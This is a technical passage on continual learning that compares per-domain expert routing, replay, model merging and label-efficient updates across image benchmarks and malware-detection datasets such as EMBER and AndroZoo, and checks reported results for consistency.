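where $\mu_e$ is the average feature vector of domain $e$. The quantity being minimised is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the features vary within a domain and which of them vary together, so a difference counts for less in directions where images of the same domain differ anyway.

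Suppose images have two features. Within each domain, the first has variance 9, perhaps because it reflects the size of the object, and the second has variance 0.25, perhaps because it reflects the thickness of outlines. The average is $(0, 0)$ in domain A and $(4, 2)$ in domain B. An image at $(3, 0)$ is closer to B by ordinary squared distance (9 to A, 5 to B) but closer to A by squared Mahalanobis distance ($9/9 = 1$ to A, $1/9 + 4/0.25 \approx 16.1$ to B). On Office-Home, routing by ordinary distance sent 37% of images to the wrong domain, compared with 17% for Mahalanobis distance, with all domains weighted equally.

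With 768 features, $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate from a modest number of images. The router therefore blends 99% of the measured matrix $S$ with 1% of a simple one that has the same average variance:

$$\Sigma = 0.99\,S + 0.01\,\frac{\operatorname{tr} S}{768}\,I.$$

SOYO trains its router on features sampled from a statistical model of each domain, but it did better on all three benchmarks when Oh and colleagues replaced that router with an untrained one. On CDDB-Hard, its final accuracy rose from 79.2% to 86.5%. Most of the accuracy lost with the trained router was on SAN, the smallest domain. SOYO's expert for SAN classified 82% of SAN images correctly, but the complete system got only 46% right because its router sent many of them to other experts.

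### Thirteen learners under one protocol

Oh and colleagues compared twelve published methods with their own, Lamarck, whose experts have prompts in the first five blocks and adapters after the other seven. All thirteen used the same frozen backbone, data splits and domain order, trained for 15 passes through each domain, and kept no old images. Each result is an average over five random seeds. The table shows final accuracy in per cent. Methods that have a router use their own.

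| Method | Trainable additions | DomainNet | Office-Home | CDDB-Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODA-Prompt | shared prompts | 50.6 | 86.6 | 72.9 | 70.1 |
| OS-Prompt | shared prompts | 49.7 | 86.3 | 72.8 | 69.6 |
| OS-Prompt++ | shared prompts | 49.7 | 86.3 | 72.7 | 69.6 |
| KA-Prompt | shared prompts | 50.6 | 85.9 | 75.0 | 70.5 |
| CPS-Prompt | shared prompts | 50.0 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 69.1 |
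| UniPrompt-CL | shared prompts | 47.6 | 87.0 | 76.1 | 70.2 |
| S-iPrompt | a prompt per domain | 65.8 | 87.0 | 85.6 | 79.5 |
| HiDe-Prompt | a prompt per domain | 64.5 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 79.7 |
| EASE | an adapter per domain | 61.4 | 86.7 | 67.1 | 71.7 |
| SOYO | a prompt and adapters per domain | 69.9 | 85.1 | 79.2 | 78.1 |
| Hash | shared prompts, gated per domain | 58.9 | 88.6 | 87.8 | 78.4 |
| CONEC-LoRA | LoRA, partly shared and partly per domain | 68.2 | 87.8 | 80.0 | 78.6 |
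| Lamarck | prompts and adapters per domain | 69.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 83.6 |

On DomainNet, every method with per-domain parts beat every fully shared method by at least eight points. On Office-Home, all thirteen methods scored within four points of each other, with no discernible difference between the two designs. On CDDB-Hard, methods with per-domain parts generally did better, though one of them, EASE, did worse than every shared method.

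This comparison comes from the paper that introduced the winning method, and learning rates were not tuned for any method on these data. Some of the other methods might do better with tuning. The finding about shared and separate additions is more reliable than the ranking because it rests on a large gap between two groups of methods developed by other people.

### Why the wrong expert is often right

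The Mahalanobis router sends a fair number of images to the wrong expert, but this lowers accuracy only slightly. The table shows the effect on Lamarck, with accuracies in per cent.

| | DomainNet | Office-Home | CDDB-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images sent to another domain's expert | 11.9 | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| Final accuracy with the right expert for every image | 71.93 | 89.29 | 94.78 |
| Final accuracy with the router | 69.46 | 88.47 | 92.94 |

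The loss was also below 2.7 points for S-iPrompt and SOYO. Even with a perfect router, Lamarck would misclassify about 28% of DomainNet's images, so the quality of the experts limits accuracy much more than routing does.

Routing errors reduce accuracy only slightly because all experts choose among the same classes, so the expert for photographs can still recognise a bicycle in a painting. On the DomainNet images that Lamarck's router misrouted, the chosen experts were right 60.1% of the time, and the correct experts would have been right 76.9% of the time. Misrouting 11.9% of images therefore lowers accuracy by $0.119 \times 16.8 = 2.0$ points when every image counts equally. In class-incremental learning, where a wrong context makes the whole answer wrong, the same errors would lower accuracy by about nine points.

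The router's mistakes also tend to fall where they do the least harm. Its most common error on DomainNet was to send a painting to the expert for photographs. It misrouted only 0.1% of the line drawings, on which no other expert got more than 17% right. Misrouting can even help if the image's own expert would have misclassified it, and with S-iPrompt on CDDB-Hard the router's choices gave slightly higher accuracy than the correct domain labels. For the sound-recognition baseline, however, guessing the domain lowered accuracy by more than eleven points.

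### Can experts rule out forgetting?

Van de Ven and colleagues argued in 2022 that no design can rule out forgetting in domain-incremental learning, although separate networks do rule it out when the model receives the task label. Frozen experts come close to a counterexample, because training on later domains doesn't change an expert's answers on its own domain. But the complete system can still get worse on that domain, because each new expert is another one the router can wrongly choose. The router has only one expert to choose from after the first stage, but five wrong choices for each image after the sixth.

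On DomainNet, five of the six per-domain baselines lost 1.1 to 2.8 points between the end of each domain's training and the end of the sequence. Hash lost 10.0, probably because its domains share one pool of prompts. The 2022 view is therefore correct in principle, but little forgetting remains where domains look different and the experts are really separate.

Experts do not remove the limit that conflicting labels impose, because the router sends every copy of a program to the same expert. Malware data split by month would probably also produce far more routing errors than DomainNet, because neighbouring months look alike. Those errors would do little harm as long as the experts for the two months make the same predictions.

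A system can do better if test inputs arrive in a meaningful order, as video frames do. Swinnen and Tuytelaars train one LoRA expert per domain on two tasks at once, the main one and a second that consists in filling in hidden parts of a frame. The second task needs no labels, so the system can go on measuring its error at it during use. An expert does worse at both tasks outside its own domain. With $\theta_0$ for the frozen weights and $\Delta_k$ for expert $k$, the system runs on the mixture

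$$\theta_0 + \sum_k c_k\,\Delta_k.$$

The coefficients $c_k$ start equal, and every 16 frames one gradient step shifts them towards the experts that best fill in the recent frames. Forgetting is useful here, because if the experts had not forgotten the other domains, how well they fill in frames would not show which domain the camera is in. Unlike a router that handles each image alone, this scheme uses information from neighbouring frames.

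### The cost of keeping experts apart

Storage now grows with the number of domains. After DomainNet's six domains, Lamarck had added 9.8 million parameters, or about 1.6 million per expert. At that rate, the experts would match the backbone in size after about 52 domains, or more than four years of monthly updates. That is a modest amount of storage for a server. Computing time can matter more. Lamarck runs the backbone twice for each image, once to route it and once to classify it, while SOYO's published code runs it once for every domain and needs about 3.6 times as many operations.

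A system could also keep its pool of experts small by pruning. *DIMoE-Adapters* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes an expert during training if it handles fewer than 5% of the inputs and its gradients have shrunk, and copies a heavily used expert if its gradients become unusually erratic. The main test uses eleven image datasets with different classes, so it is not domain-incremental. On that test, growing and pruning raised final accuracy from 85.6% to 89.0%, with a third fewer trainable parameters than an earlier method with a fixed number of experts. If an input lies far from every known dataset, the router uses the unmodified backbone, which is a sensible precaution for any system that may meet a domain it has not trained on.

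Separate experts also cannot learn from each other, and Li and colleagues found that under strict separation, rare classes gain nothing from later domains. They train three small experts per domain. One uses the ordinary loss, which favours common classes. The loss for the other two adds a multiple of the logarithm of each class's share of the data to its score, during training only, which keeps them from learning to prefer common classes. A selector then weights the experts of all domains instead of choosing one. It trains on artificial features, sampled in equal numbers per class from stored averages and covariances. An expert trained on many examples of a traffic sign in the fourth domain can then help classify images of that sign from the first domain, where it was rare.

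KA-Prompt combines prompts from several domains by averaging them position by position. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Componential Prompt-Knowledge Alignment for Domain Incremental Learning*, argue that this works poorly if the prompts were learned independently, because the first token of one may relate to an animal's head and the first token of another to its tail. When they shuffled the tokens of an earlier method's prompts before averaging, several random orders worked better than the learned one. Their solution initializes each new prompt from old prompts that match the new domain's images, and adds a loss on mixtures of old and new prompts. It raised final accuracy on DomainNet from 58.7% to 62.9%.

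Lamarck uses a simpler method, starting each expert as a copy of the previous one. With an accurate router, this added at most 0.6 points over independently trained experts. With a poor router, trained on only two images per domain, it added 1.7 to 4.4 points.

Each expert starts as a copy of the previous one, so the final expert is what sequential fine-tuning of the additions would have produced. Used alone for every image, it scored 48.4% on DomainNet, about the same as the shared methods. Keeping the five older copies and a router raised the score to 69.5%. On Office-Home, the same step raised the score only from 85.6% to 88.5%.

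### Fine-tuning the backbone instead

Freezing the backbone limits how far a model can adapt. SLCA fine-tunes the whole backbone at a reduced learning rate, then readjusts the classification layer using stored statistics for each class. DUCT fine-tunes the backbone on each domain and merges the results into one network. In tests by Oh and colleagues, SLCA reached 68.0% on DomainNet, 90.1% on Office-Home and 89.4% on CDDB-Hard, while DUCT reached 60.0%, 88.9% and 67.6%. SLCA's mean of 82.5% was higher than that of every frozen-backbone method except Lamarck, so training a single network slowly can work well.

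Kong and colleagues obtained different figures for DUCT, with a final accuracy of 66.4% and a forgetting score of 4.1 points on DomainNet, and 71.2% and 39.0 points on CDDB-Hard. The two CDDB-Hard figures cannot both be right under the paper's own definitions. An average of 71.2% over five domains adds up to 356 points. The last domain contributes at most 100, so the first four add up to at least 256. They can therefore have lost at most 144 points from a perfect 400, an average of 36 per domain, which is less than the reported 39.0.

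By the same reasoning, DUCT's forgetting score on CDDB-Hard cannot have exceeded 27 points in the tests by Oh and colleagues. Its final accuracy on SAN was only 45%, no better than guessing between real and fake. Forgetting cannot explain that result because SAN is the last domain in the sequence, so DUCT's weakness on this benchmark is at least partly a failure to learn.

Disagreements of this size are common. The table shows the final accuracy on DomainNet that three papers report for the same methods.

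| Method | Oh and colleagues | Kong and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODA-Prompt | 50.6 | 53.6 | 55.8 |
| S-Prompts | 65.8 | – | 44.1 |
| KA-Prompt | 50.6 | – | 62.9 |
| SOYO | 69.9 | 51.2 | – |
| DUCT | 60.0 | 66.4 | – |

Xu and colleagues trained on the domains from largest to smallest, beginning with photographs, and used different training lengths and learning rates. Their S-Prompts run ended with 8.4% accuracy on line drawings and 78.4% on the last domain. A single classification layer that later domains overwrite would produce that pattern, and Xu and colleagues use such a layer in their own method. An intact set of experts should not produce it.

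The two other papers share three authors and the same domain order, yet their results for SOYO differ by 19 points. Kong and colleagues report a forgetting score of 2.0 for SOYO, so the experts in their runs learned less in the first place. They report 21.5 for CODA-Prompt. Results from both teams therefore show that separate experts forget much less than shared prompts, even where the teams differ on which method is more accurate. Differences of four or five points between methods from different papers mean very little.

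### Reinforcement fine-tuning

All these methods train on labels directly. Reinforcement fine-tuning starts instead from a model that answers in words. The model generates several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that takes images and text. They used five labelled images per class at each stage. In their own variant, RaPO, the reward for an answer is

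$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,e^{-20D}.$$

$D$ measures how much more likely the answer has become since the previous stage. It is the average change in log-probability per word or word fragment, or zero if that average is negative. An answer that has become no more likely gets a bonus of 0.5, and one with $D = 0.05$ gets 0.18. A correct answer gets one point, so the bonus mainly affects the ranking of equally correct answers. Learning without forgetting, by contrast, pulls every output towards the old one, whether or not the old one was right.

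The table compares two domain-incremental benchmarks with ImageNet-R, a class-incremental benchmark that adds 20 new classes in each of ten stages. Each cell gives final accuracy, then the forgetting score.

| Method | DomainNet | Office-Home | ImageNet-R, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.1 / 1.3 | 91.1 / 1.0 | 64.5 / 39.8 |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning (GRPO) | 64.5 / 0.3 | 92.8 / 0.6 | 74.7 / 20.0 |
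| RaPO | 66.3 / 0.2 | 93.6 / 0.5 | 85.9 / 4.7 |
| Joint training with GRPO | 68.5 | 94.7 | 91.5 |

When new classes were added, reinforcement fine-tuning halved forgetting and RaPO nearly removed it. Forgetting was already small when new domains were added. Ordinary fine-tuning with no protection against forgetting lost only 1.3 points on DomainNet, and neither elastic weight consolidation nor learning without forgetting improved on its final accuracy.

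Lou and colleagues attribute the difference to the fixed set of classes, which avoids confusion between old and new ones. That cannot be the whole reason, because the shared prompt methods lost about 20 points on DomainNet with the same fixed classes. The small amount of training probably matters too. Training used 1,725 images per domain, five for each of 345 classes, and went through them twice, so the model's weights had little opportunity to change. The model also chose its answer from a list of class names in the question, and it had already learned the meaning of words such as "bicycle" before this training.

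### Were the new domains new?

Lou and colleagues chose a small model partly because stronger recent ones may already recognise what these benchmarks test, which would make any gain from continual learning hard to see. Their own results raise the same doubt, because their comparison leaves out the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. It is therefore unclear how much of the 63% accuracy on DomainNet came from the training.

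Other experiments show how much a backbone can already do before it is trained on a task. CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text, can classify pictures from the names of the classes alone. In tests by Qin and colleagues, it recognised 89.0% of pet breeds and 88.5% of dishes without further training, and fine-tuning on each dataset raised these to 94.7% and 92.7%. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 54.9% to 98.9% on satellite images and from 24.3% to 62.0% on types of aircraft. The gains were smaller on pets and food, which were largely familiar to CLIP from pretraining, than on satellite images, which were new to it.

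DomainNet is similarly uneven for a backbone trained on photographs. Lamarck's adapters left accuracy on photographs at 87.2% but raised it on line drawings from 64.1% to 69.8%. The backbone needs even less adaptation on Office-Home. A single classification layer on its frozen features, trained on all four domains at once, reached 87.0%, and the thirteen sequential methods scored between 85.1% and 88.6%. A good result on Office-Home is therefore weak evidence that a method can learn new domains without forgetting old ones.

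A fair test needs domains that did not exist when the pretraining data was collected. CDDB-Hard comes close for these backbones, since ImageNet's photographs are older than the generators that made the fakes. It is also the benchmark where the methods differ most, with scores from 67.1% to 92.9%. A classification layer trained on the frozen features from every domain at once scored 80.6%. The pretrained features were useful, but the choice of method still mattered. Malware written after pretraining would be a stricter test, because the backbone cannot have trained on it.

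## What happens when a classifier is retrained on data in time order?

Researchers don't choose the order in which malware appears, and the differences between one month's programs and the next's are less distinct than those between drawings and photographs. When developers update a detector on only the newest programs, its average accuracy is only a few points lower than with joint training. Its accuracy on old malware can drop much more, and the average easily hides this.

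### A year of Windows programs and nine years of Android apps

EMBER stores 2,381 numbers for each program instead of the program itself. The numbers describe features including the file's header, the functions it imports, its text strings and how often each byte value occurs. For the MADAR study of 2025, Rahman and colleagues used EMBER's programs from 2018, month by month. Their monthly counts add up to 351,000 benign and 400,000 malicious programs.

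The Android data came from AndroZoo, a public collection of apps, and consisted of 677,756 benign and 80,690 malicious apps from 2008 to 2016, split into nine yearly stages. An app counted as malicious if at least four of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, had flagged it. Each app's features include the permissions it requests and the suspicious system functions it calls.

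The malicious programs in EMBER belong to 2,899 families, and the mix changes fast. Of the 913 families in January's data, only 551 recurred in February, when 425 others appeared. Emotet, the most persistent family, was among the ten most common in 11 of the 12 months, and the next most persistent, Fareit, in eight. The class proportions also changed, with malicious programs making up 48% of August's data and 65% of October's.

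The detector's job probably becomes less difficult than the number of new families suggests, because a new family can share features with older ones and the detector only has to tell malicious from benign. In 2022 experiments on the same data, Rahman and colleagues found that sequential fine-tuning stayed above 91% at every stage, and concluded that the distribution had not changed dramatically during the year.

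### What the newest data alone costs

In the MADAR study, sequential fine-tuning had an average incremental accuracy of 93.1% on EMBER, compared with 96.4% for joint training. On AndroZoo the figures were 94.4% and 97.3%. These gaps of about three points are much smaller than the gap of nearly 40 points on the domain-incremental version of Split MNIST, but fine-tuning still made about twice as many errors as joint training on both EMBER and AndroZoo.

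The average score is a poor measure of how the detector treats old malware at the end of the year. On EMBER, January's test data carry 26% of the weight and December's carry less than 1%, and the two methods are identical in the first stage because there is no old data yet. The gap between the methods also reflects more than forgetting, because joint training benefits from having more examples.

Accuracy is a weak measure on AndroZoo because about 89% of the apps are benign. A detector that called every app benign would be 89% accurate, only five points below sequential fine-tuning. If all of fine-tuning's errors were missed malware, it would be missing about half of the malicious apps. Rahman and colleagues also computed precision, recall and F1 for some of their experiments and report that their conclusions did not change, but the published results are accuracies.

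*RETROFIT* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested a malware detector separately on old and new data. The study used 259,235 Android apps from AndroZoo, dated 2014 to 2018 and about a tenth of them malicious, and updated the detector once a year. The table shows F1 in per cent, which combines *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, with *recall*, the share of malware caught. F1 gives no credit for recognising benign apps. "Earlier years" means the test data of all years before the latest update.

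| | Earlier years, after 2015 | Earlier years, after 2016 | Earlier years, after 2017 | Earlier years, after 2018 | 2018's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2014, never updated | 96.9 | 92.5 | 87.3 | 75.9 | 42.5 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 90.1 | 82.5 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 94.2 |
| Learning without forgetting | 92.0 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 65.6 | 91.9 |
| RETROFIT | 93.5 | 92.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 94.0 |
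| Joint training | 96.7 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 93.8 |

After four updates, fine-tuning was excellent on the newest apps but 29 points behind joint training on the earlier ones. On the earlier years, it also did worse than the detector left unchanged since 2014, although that detector had never trained on apps from 2015 to 2017.

This conflicts with the MADAR result less than it seems to. If precision and recall are both 65.6% and a tenth of the apps are malicious, missed malware and false alarms each make up about 3.5% of all apps, so accuracy is 93%. With an F1 of 94.3%, accuracy would be 98.8%. A gap of 29 points in F1 can therefore be a gap of six in accuracy, and averaging over the early stages would shrink it further.

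### Why old malware still matters

An antivirus product can recognise an exact copy of a known program by its *signature*, a stored fingerprint, without machine learning. A slightly modified copy no longer matches the signature, so the product depends on the classifier to detect its similarity to the original. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small number of families dominate Android malware for years and that new variants of them keep appearing. Old samples are therefore also evidence about current threats. New variants often reuse old code (*SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026), so forgetting the old version can make the new one harder to detect.

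An attacker can also bring back a forgotten malware strain on purpose, as in the retrograde attack, whereas nobody benefits from showing an image classifier old kinds of images. Forgetting harms users even without an attack, because a detector that no longer recognises an old but legitimate program may block it.

### Why did standard replay do worse than nothing?

Standard replay, the obvious protection against forgetting, performed badly in the MADAR experiments. On EMBER, experience replay scored 80.6% with 1,000 stored programs, more than 12 points below unprotected fine-tuning, and 70.0% with 400,000. A-GEM scored almost the same. On AndroZoo, experience replay scored between 40% and 49%.

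Rahman and colleagues offer two reasons why methods designed for images do poorly on malware. First, the features obey strict constraints, because a file will not run unless its header, imports and sections fit together. Second, malware is very diverse, even within a family. In a two-dimensional map of January's malware, the larger families split into scattered clusters, some of them closer to other families than to the rest of their own. A few stored examples may miss many of these clusters.

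The first reason is plausible for generative replay, which has to invent realistic programs. The three generative methods scored between 93.1% and 93.4% on EMBER, no better than fine-tuning, and about a point below fine-tuning on AndroZoo. Neither reason explains the collapse of experience replay, because a simpler baseline also replayed real programs and worked well with the same programs, features and drift. This baseline kept all the old data and added a random sample of it to the new data before each stage. It scored 93.6% on EMBER with 1,000 old programs and 96.0% with 400,000. If scattered pockets were the problem, a larger buffer should have covered more of them, yet experience replay got worse as its buffer grew.

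Since 89% of the AndroZoo apps are benign, a detector with 40% accuracy must be flagging more than half of the benign apps as malicious. Forgetting a few old malware families could not cause that. Replay that greatly overrepresented malware could, though this would not explain the failure on EMBER, where the classes are nearly balanced. The way the method mixed old and new examples, or its settings, seems a more likely cause than the nature of malware, but the experiments do not isolate the cause.

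Other results support this reading. In the 2022 study, experience replay was the best of the protective methods on EMBER's task-incremental test, at 94.0%, with the same kind of features. When Ghiani and colleagues replayed just 200 stored apps on two Android datasets, the detector did slightly better than with plain fine-tuning. A-GEM, trained with full labels, was the strongest method on future malware in Amalapuram and colleagues' tests on AndroZoo apps from 2019 to 2021. Their measure does not depend on the detector's alarm threshold, so a badly placed threshold would not have affected their results.

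### Choosing typical and unusual programs

MADAR is a replay method built on the observation that families are diverse. Before each new stage it selects old examples in four steps:

1. It divides the replay budget between malware and benign programs, half and half on EMBER and one to nine on AndroZoo.
2. It divides the malware share among the families, either in proportion to their size or equally. A family smaller than its quota goes in whole.
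3. Within each family, it fills half the quota with typical programs and half with unusual ones.
4. It picks the benign programs at random.

MADAR finds unusual programs with an *isolation forest*, which repeatedly splits the data at random until each program is separated from the rest. Outliers need fewer splits than typical programs, so MADAR treats the tenth of a family that is easiest to isolate as unusual. In a family of 1,000 programs with a quota of 100, it takes 50 of the 100 unusual programs and 50 of the 900 typical ones, which makes an unusual program nine times as likely to be chosen. A variant that runs the isolation forest on 128 values from the detector's last hidden layer, instead of the raw features, gives similar results.

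The table shows average incremental accuracy in per cent for the proportional version.

| Old examples replayed | EMBER, experience replay | EMBER, random sample | EMBER, MADAR | AndroZoo, random sample | AndroZoo, MADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80.6 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 95.3 | 95.8 |
| 10,000 | 73.5 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| 50,000 | 70.5 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| 200,000 | 70.0 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 97.0 |
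| 400,000 | 70.0 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 97.2 | 97.0 |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that on AndroZoo, MADAR with 50,000 examples came within 0.4 points of joint training, which used 680,000. But a random sample of 50,000 did exactly as well. Careful selection gained about half a point with small budgets and nothing with large ones. It mattered far more when the task was to name the malware family. With 100 replayed examples on EMBER, MADAR reached 68.0% and random sampling 51.9%, presumably because 100 random examples cannot cover up to 100 families. The domain-incremental task has only two classes to cover.

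The 50,000 and 680,000 figures are not quite comparable, because MADAR trains on its 50,000 old apps plus all of the new year's apps. It also chooses the old apps from a pool that keeps every stage's data, so the budget limits training but not storage. The same is true of random sampling. In the early stages, a large budget covers all the past data. On EMBER, 400,000 examples are enough to replay everything until about September, so the last row is close to joint training by construction.

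Random sampling from a complete archive is a strong and very simple option for a company with enough disk space. In the 2022 study, replaying a random 20% of the archive at each stage gave 95.0% average accuracy, compared with 96.4% for joint training, and took about half the training time. Replaying even 1% raised accuracy from 93.0% to 93.9%, although by the monthly counts this added no more than about 7% to any month's training data.

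### Merging old and new models without old data

Some developers cannot keep an archive, because rules on sharing and retention may cover malware samples and proprietary software. RETROFIT, the method in the table above, keeps only the old model. An update has three steps. The old weights $W_{\text{old}}$ stay frozen while a low-rank correction $AB$ trains on the new year's apps, with $A$ a fixed random matrix and only $B$ learning. The method then learns a mask $M$ that scales or switches off individual entries of $B$. Finally it merges the result into a single set of weights:

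$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} + A\,(M \odot B),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The model does not grow from year to year.

The mask controls how much of the update is kept. To train it, the algorithm compares the old model with the adapted one on each new app. If the old model gives the right label with high confidence, the merged model learns to match its answer. If the old model has low confidence and the adapted one has high confidence, the merged model learns from the adapted one. Learning without Forgetting has no such filter, and after 2018 its performance on earlier years was no better than fine-tuning's. RETROFIT closed 77% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training on those years, with almost no loss on the newest apps.

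He and colleagues explain this partly by geometry. A low-rank update with a random $A$ should be nearly at right angles to earlier updates and to the gradients of old data, so it should change old answers little. The argument holds only if the rank is far below the square root of the layer's input size. At the rank of 512 they used, the layer would need many more than 262,144 inputs, which no ordinary hidden layer has. Their sensitivity test does not fit the theory well either. Halving the rank to 256 should have reduced interference, but it lowered retention (the final score on old years relative to the best score reached on them) from 92.3% to 86.4%. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is, since removing the low-rank constraint altogether did cut retention by about a tenth.

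Training a separate detector for each year and combining their votes kept nearly as much old knowledge, with a retention of 90.5%, but scored only 87.6% on apps from 2018, against 94.0% for RETROFIT. The detectors from earlier years outvoted the one trained on the new malware.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FreeMOCA*, merge models in a more direct way. They fine-tune on the new data and then average the weights before and after, layer by layer:

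$$\theta^{(\ell)} = (1 - \lambda_\ell)\,\theta^{(\ell)}_{\text{old}} + \lambda_\ell\,\theta^{(\ell)}_{\text{new}}.$$

The layers that changed most get the smallest $\lambda_\ell$, so they move back furthest towards the old model. This relies on the two models being close enough that weights between theirs also work, which is likely, since training on each stage starts from the previous solution.

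In the two-weight model, the weights were $(0.1, 0.3)$ after domain A and $(0.7, -0.3)$ after domain B. Their average is $(0.4, 0)$, which gives an output of 0.4 for both malicious programs. Learning without forgetting ended at the same point. The averaged model labels both programs correctly, but neither output matches its target, because averaging can only give a point on the line between the two models, and the shared solution $(1, 0)$ is not on it.

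On the domain-incremental sequences, FreeMOCA reached 93.6% accuracy on EMBER and 97.0% on AndroZoo. MADAR reports 93.1% and 94.4% for fine-tuning, but with a different network, so the comparison is rough. The gain on EMBER looks negligible. The AndroZoo result is more promising, although accuracy is not very informative there. FreeMOCA's large gains came when the classes were new. On EMBER's family test, it raised accuracy from 22.9% to 66.3%, compared with 88.5% for joint training.

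### Caught before the update, missed after it

Even a detector whose accuracy on old data holds steady may start missing particular programs that it used to catch. Ghiani and colleagues call this *security regression* and measure it by counting *negative flips*, the examples that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose a detector is right about eight of ten programs. One update makes it miss one of the eight and corrects nothing. Another makes it miss three and corrects the two it had wrong. Both end at seven out of ten. If the model before the update was the best so far, then

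$$\text{forgetting} = \text{negative flips} - \text{positive flips},$$

where positive flips are the errors that the update repaired. Forgetting is one in ten both times, but negative flips are one in ten and then three in ten. A customer whose computer was protected last month will care about the difference.

They tested this on two sets of Android apps, each split into three-month stages. ELSA has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and TESSERACT has apps from 2014 to 2018. After each update, they compared the new model with the previous one on the data seen so far. The table shows the average percentage of malware per update that the previous model caught but the new one missed, along with F1, also as a percentage.

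| Method | ELSA, newly missed | ELSA, F1 | TESSERACT, newly missed | TESSERACT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 3.17 | 84.5 | 2.92 | 88.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 3.38 | 84.5 | 2.93 | 88.8 |
| Replay of 200 stored apps | 2.76 | 84.6 | 2.28 | 89.2 |
| Learning without forgetting | 1.48 | 85.8 | 1.87 | 89.4 |
| Flip penalty | 1.05 | 86.5 | 1.75 | 88.0 |
| Retraining on all data | 1.16 | 87.8 | 0.54 | 93.9 |

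At each update, the classifier newly missed about 3% of the malware, and other kinds of detector newly missed up to 6 or 7%. It newly misclassified less than 0.5% of benign apps. Even retraining on all the data did not eliminate these new errors.

The flip penalty, called *positive-congruent training*, adds a term to the loss that pulls the new model's outputs towards the old model's, with extra weight on examples that the old model got right. On ELSA, it cut flips by at least half. With the settings that Ghiani and colleagues chose, every example gets a weight of 1 and those the old model got right get 1.5, so the method is close to learning without forgetting. Learning without forgetting alone achieved most of the reduction in flips, and on TESSERACT it did so with a higher F1 than any other method except full retraining.

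The penalty also makes the detector more cautious, which the flip rate does not show, because a detector that catches less malware has fewer detections to lose. When Ghiani and colleagues tested on current and future TESSERACT data, the penalty lowered the rate of newly missed malware from 2.1% to 0.8%, but overall recall fell from 70.8% to 61.9%. On a deeper network that reads an app's instructions in sequence, recall on ELSA dropped from 76.3% to 63.9%. Preserving more of the detections that existing customers rely on is not worthwhile if the detector then misses many more new threats.

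### When only a few programs have labels

The experiments so far assume that every new program comes with a correct label. According to Amalapuram and colleagues, a human analyst can review about 80 samples a day, while antivirus companies receive hundreds of thousands. Automatic verdicts from services like VirusTotal take less work, but they can keep changing for weeks or months. A wrong label in a replay buffer does lasting damage because the detector trains on it again at every later stage.

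SEED retrains a malware detector in stages when only some of the programs have labels. In the first stages, a random 20% of the programs are labelled. For each unlabelled program, the algorithm searches the buffer for a labelled one with a similar internal representation and trains the detector to give both the same answer. If none is close enough, it skips the program. It also removes the part of each update that points along the gradients of malware from earlier stages. Later stages start with no labels, and an analyst labels a fixed number of programs each month.

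Sending the analyst the programs closest to the stored examples, half near benign ones and half near malicious ones, worked better than sending those least like anything in the buffer. Most of the least similar programs were benign, and labelling them biased the detector towards calling everything benign. To limit the harm from labels that might still change, Amalapuram and colleagues also tried waiting one, three or eleven months before adding new examples to the buffer.

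The measure for detecting malware from the later stages was the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over time, where 1 is perfect. On BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020, SEED scored 0.810. An earlier method that groups similar malware together scored 0.795 with full labels and 0.613 with 20% of them. On AndroZoo apps from 2019 to 2021, SEED scored 0.855, while the earlier method scored 0.879 with full labels and 0.780 with 20%. Labels still made a large difference on the Android data, where elastic weight consolidation and A-GEM scored 0.930 and 0.938 with full labels.

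Updating a classifier with fewer labels can reduce forgetting. He and colleagues repeated their yearly updates with labels for only 5,000 apps per update instead of all of them. Retention under plain fine-tuning rose from 66.6% to 84.2%, while performance on new apps fell by about 2%. Training on less new data probably changed the weights less, so the detector kept more of what it had learned. Adding RETROFIT raised retention by a further tenth, with a similar improvement over 48 monthly updates of 500 labels each.

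## When is the past worth remembering?

With fewer labels per update, He and colleagues' Android detector forgot less but did slightly worse on new apps. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the detector will have to classify next. Research on continual learning often conflates the goal of equal accuracy on every domain seen so far, which final accuracy measures, with the goal of accuracy on data that arrives after training, which matters to the people who use the model.

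### The break-even point

Suppose model A trained mostly on recent data and is right about 95% of new-style inputs and 80% of old-style ones. Model B trained with some protection against forgetting and is right about 92% of both. If a share $q$ of future inputs resembles the old data, A's accuracy is $95 - 15q$ per cent, while B's is 92 whatever $q$ is. A is therefore better only if fewer than 20% of future inputs resemble the old ones. In general, if A leads by $g$ points on new inputs and trails by $l$ points on old ones, the break-even share is

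$$q^* = \frac{g}{g + l} = \frac{3}{3 + 12} = 0.2.$$

Final accuracy fixes $q$ in advance. With ten domains, nine of them old-style, it weights the results as if 90% of future inputs will be old-style, which gives A 81.5% and B 92%. If only one input in ten were old-style, A would serve customers better, with 93.5% against 92%.

If a mistake on an old input does $k$ times as much harm as one on a new input, the threshold becomes $g/(g + kl)$, which is 4.8% for $k = 5$. In security, attackers partly control $q$, because they can raise it with a retrograde attack.

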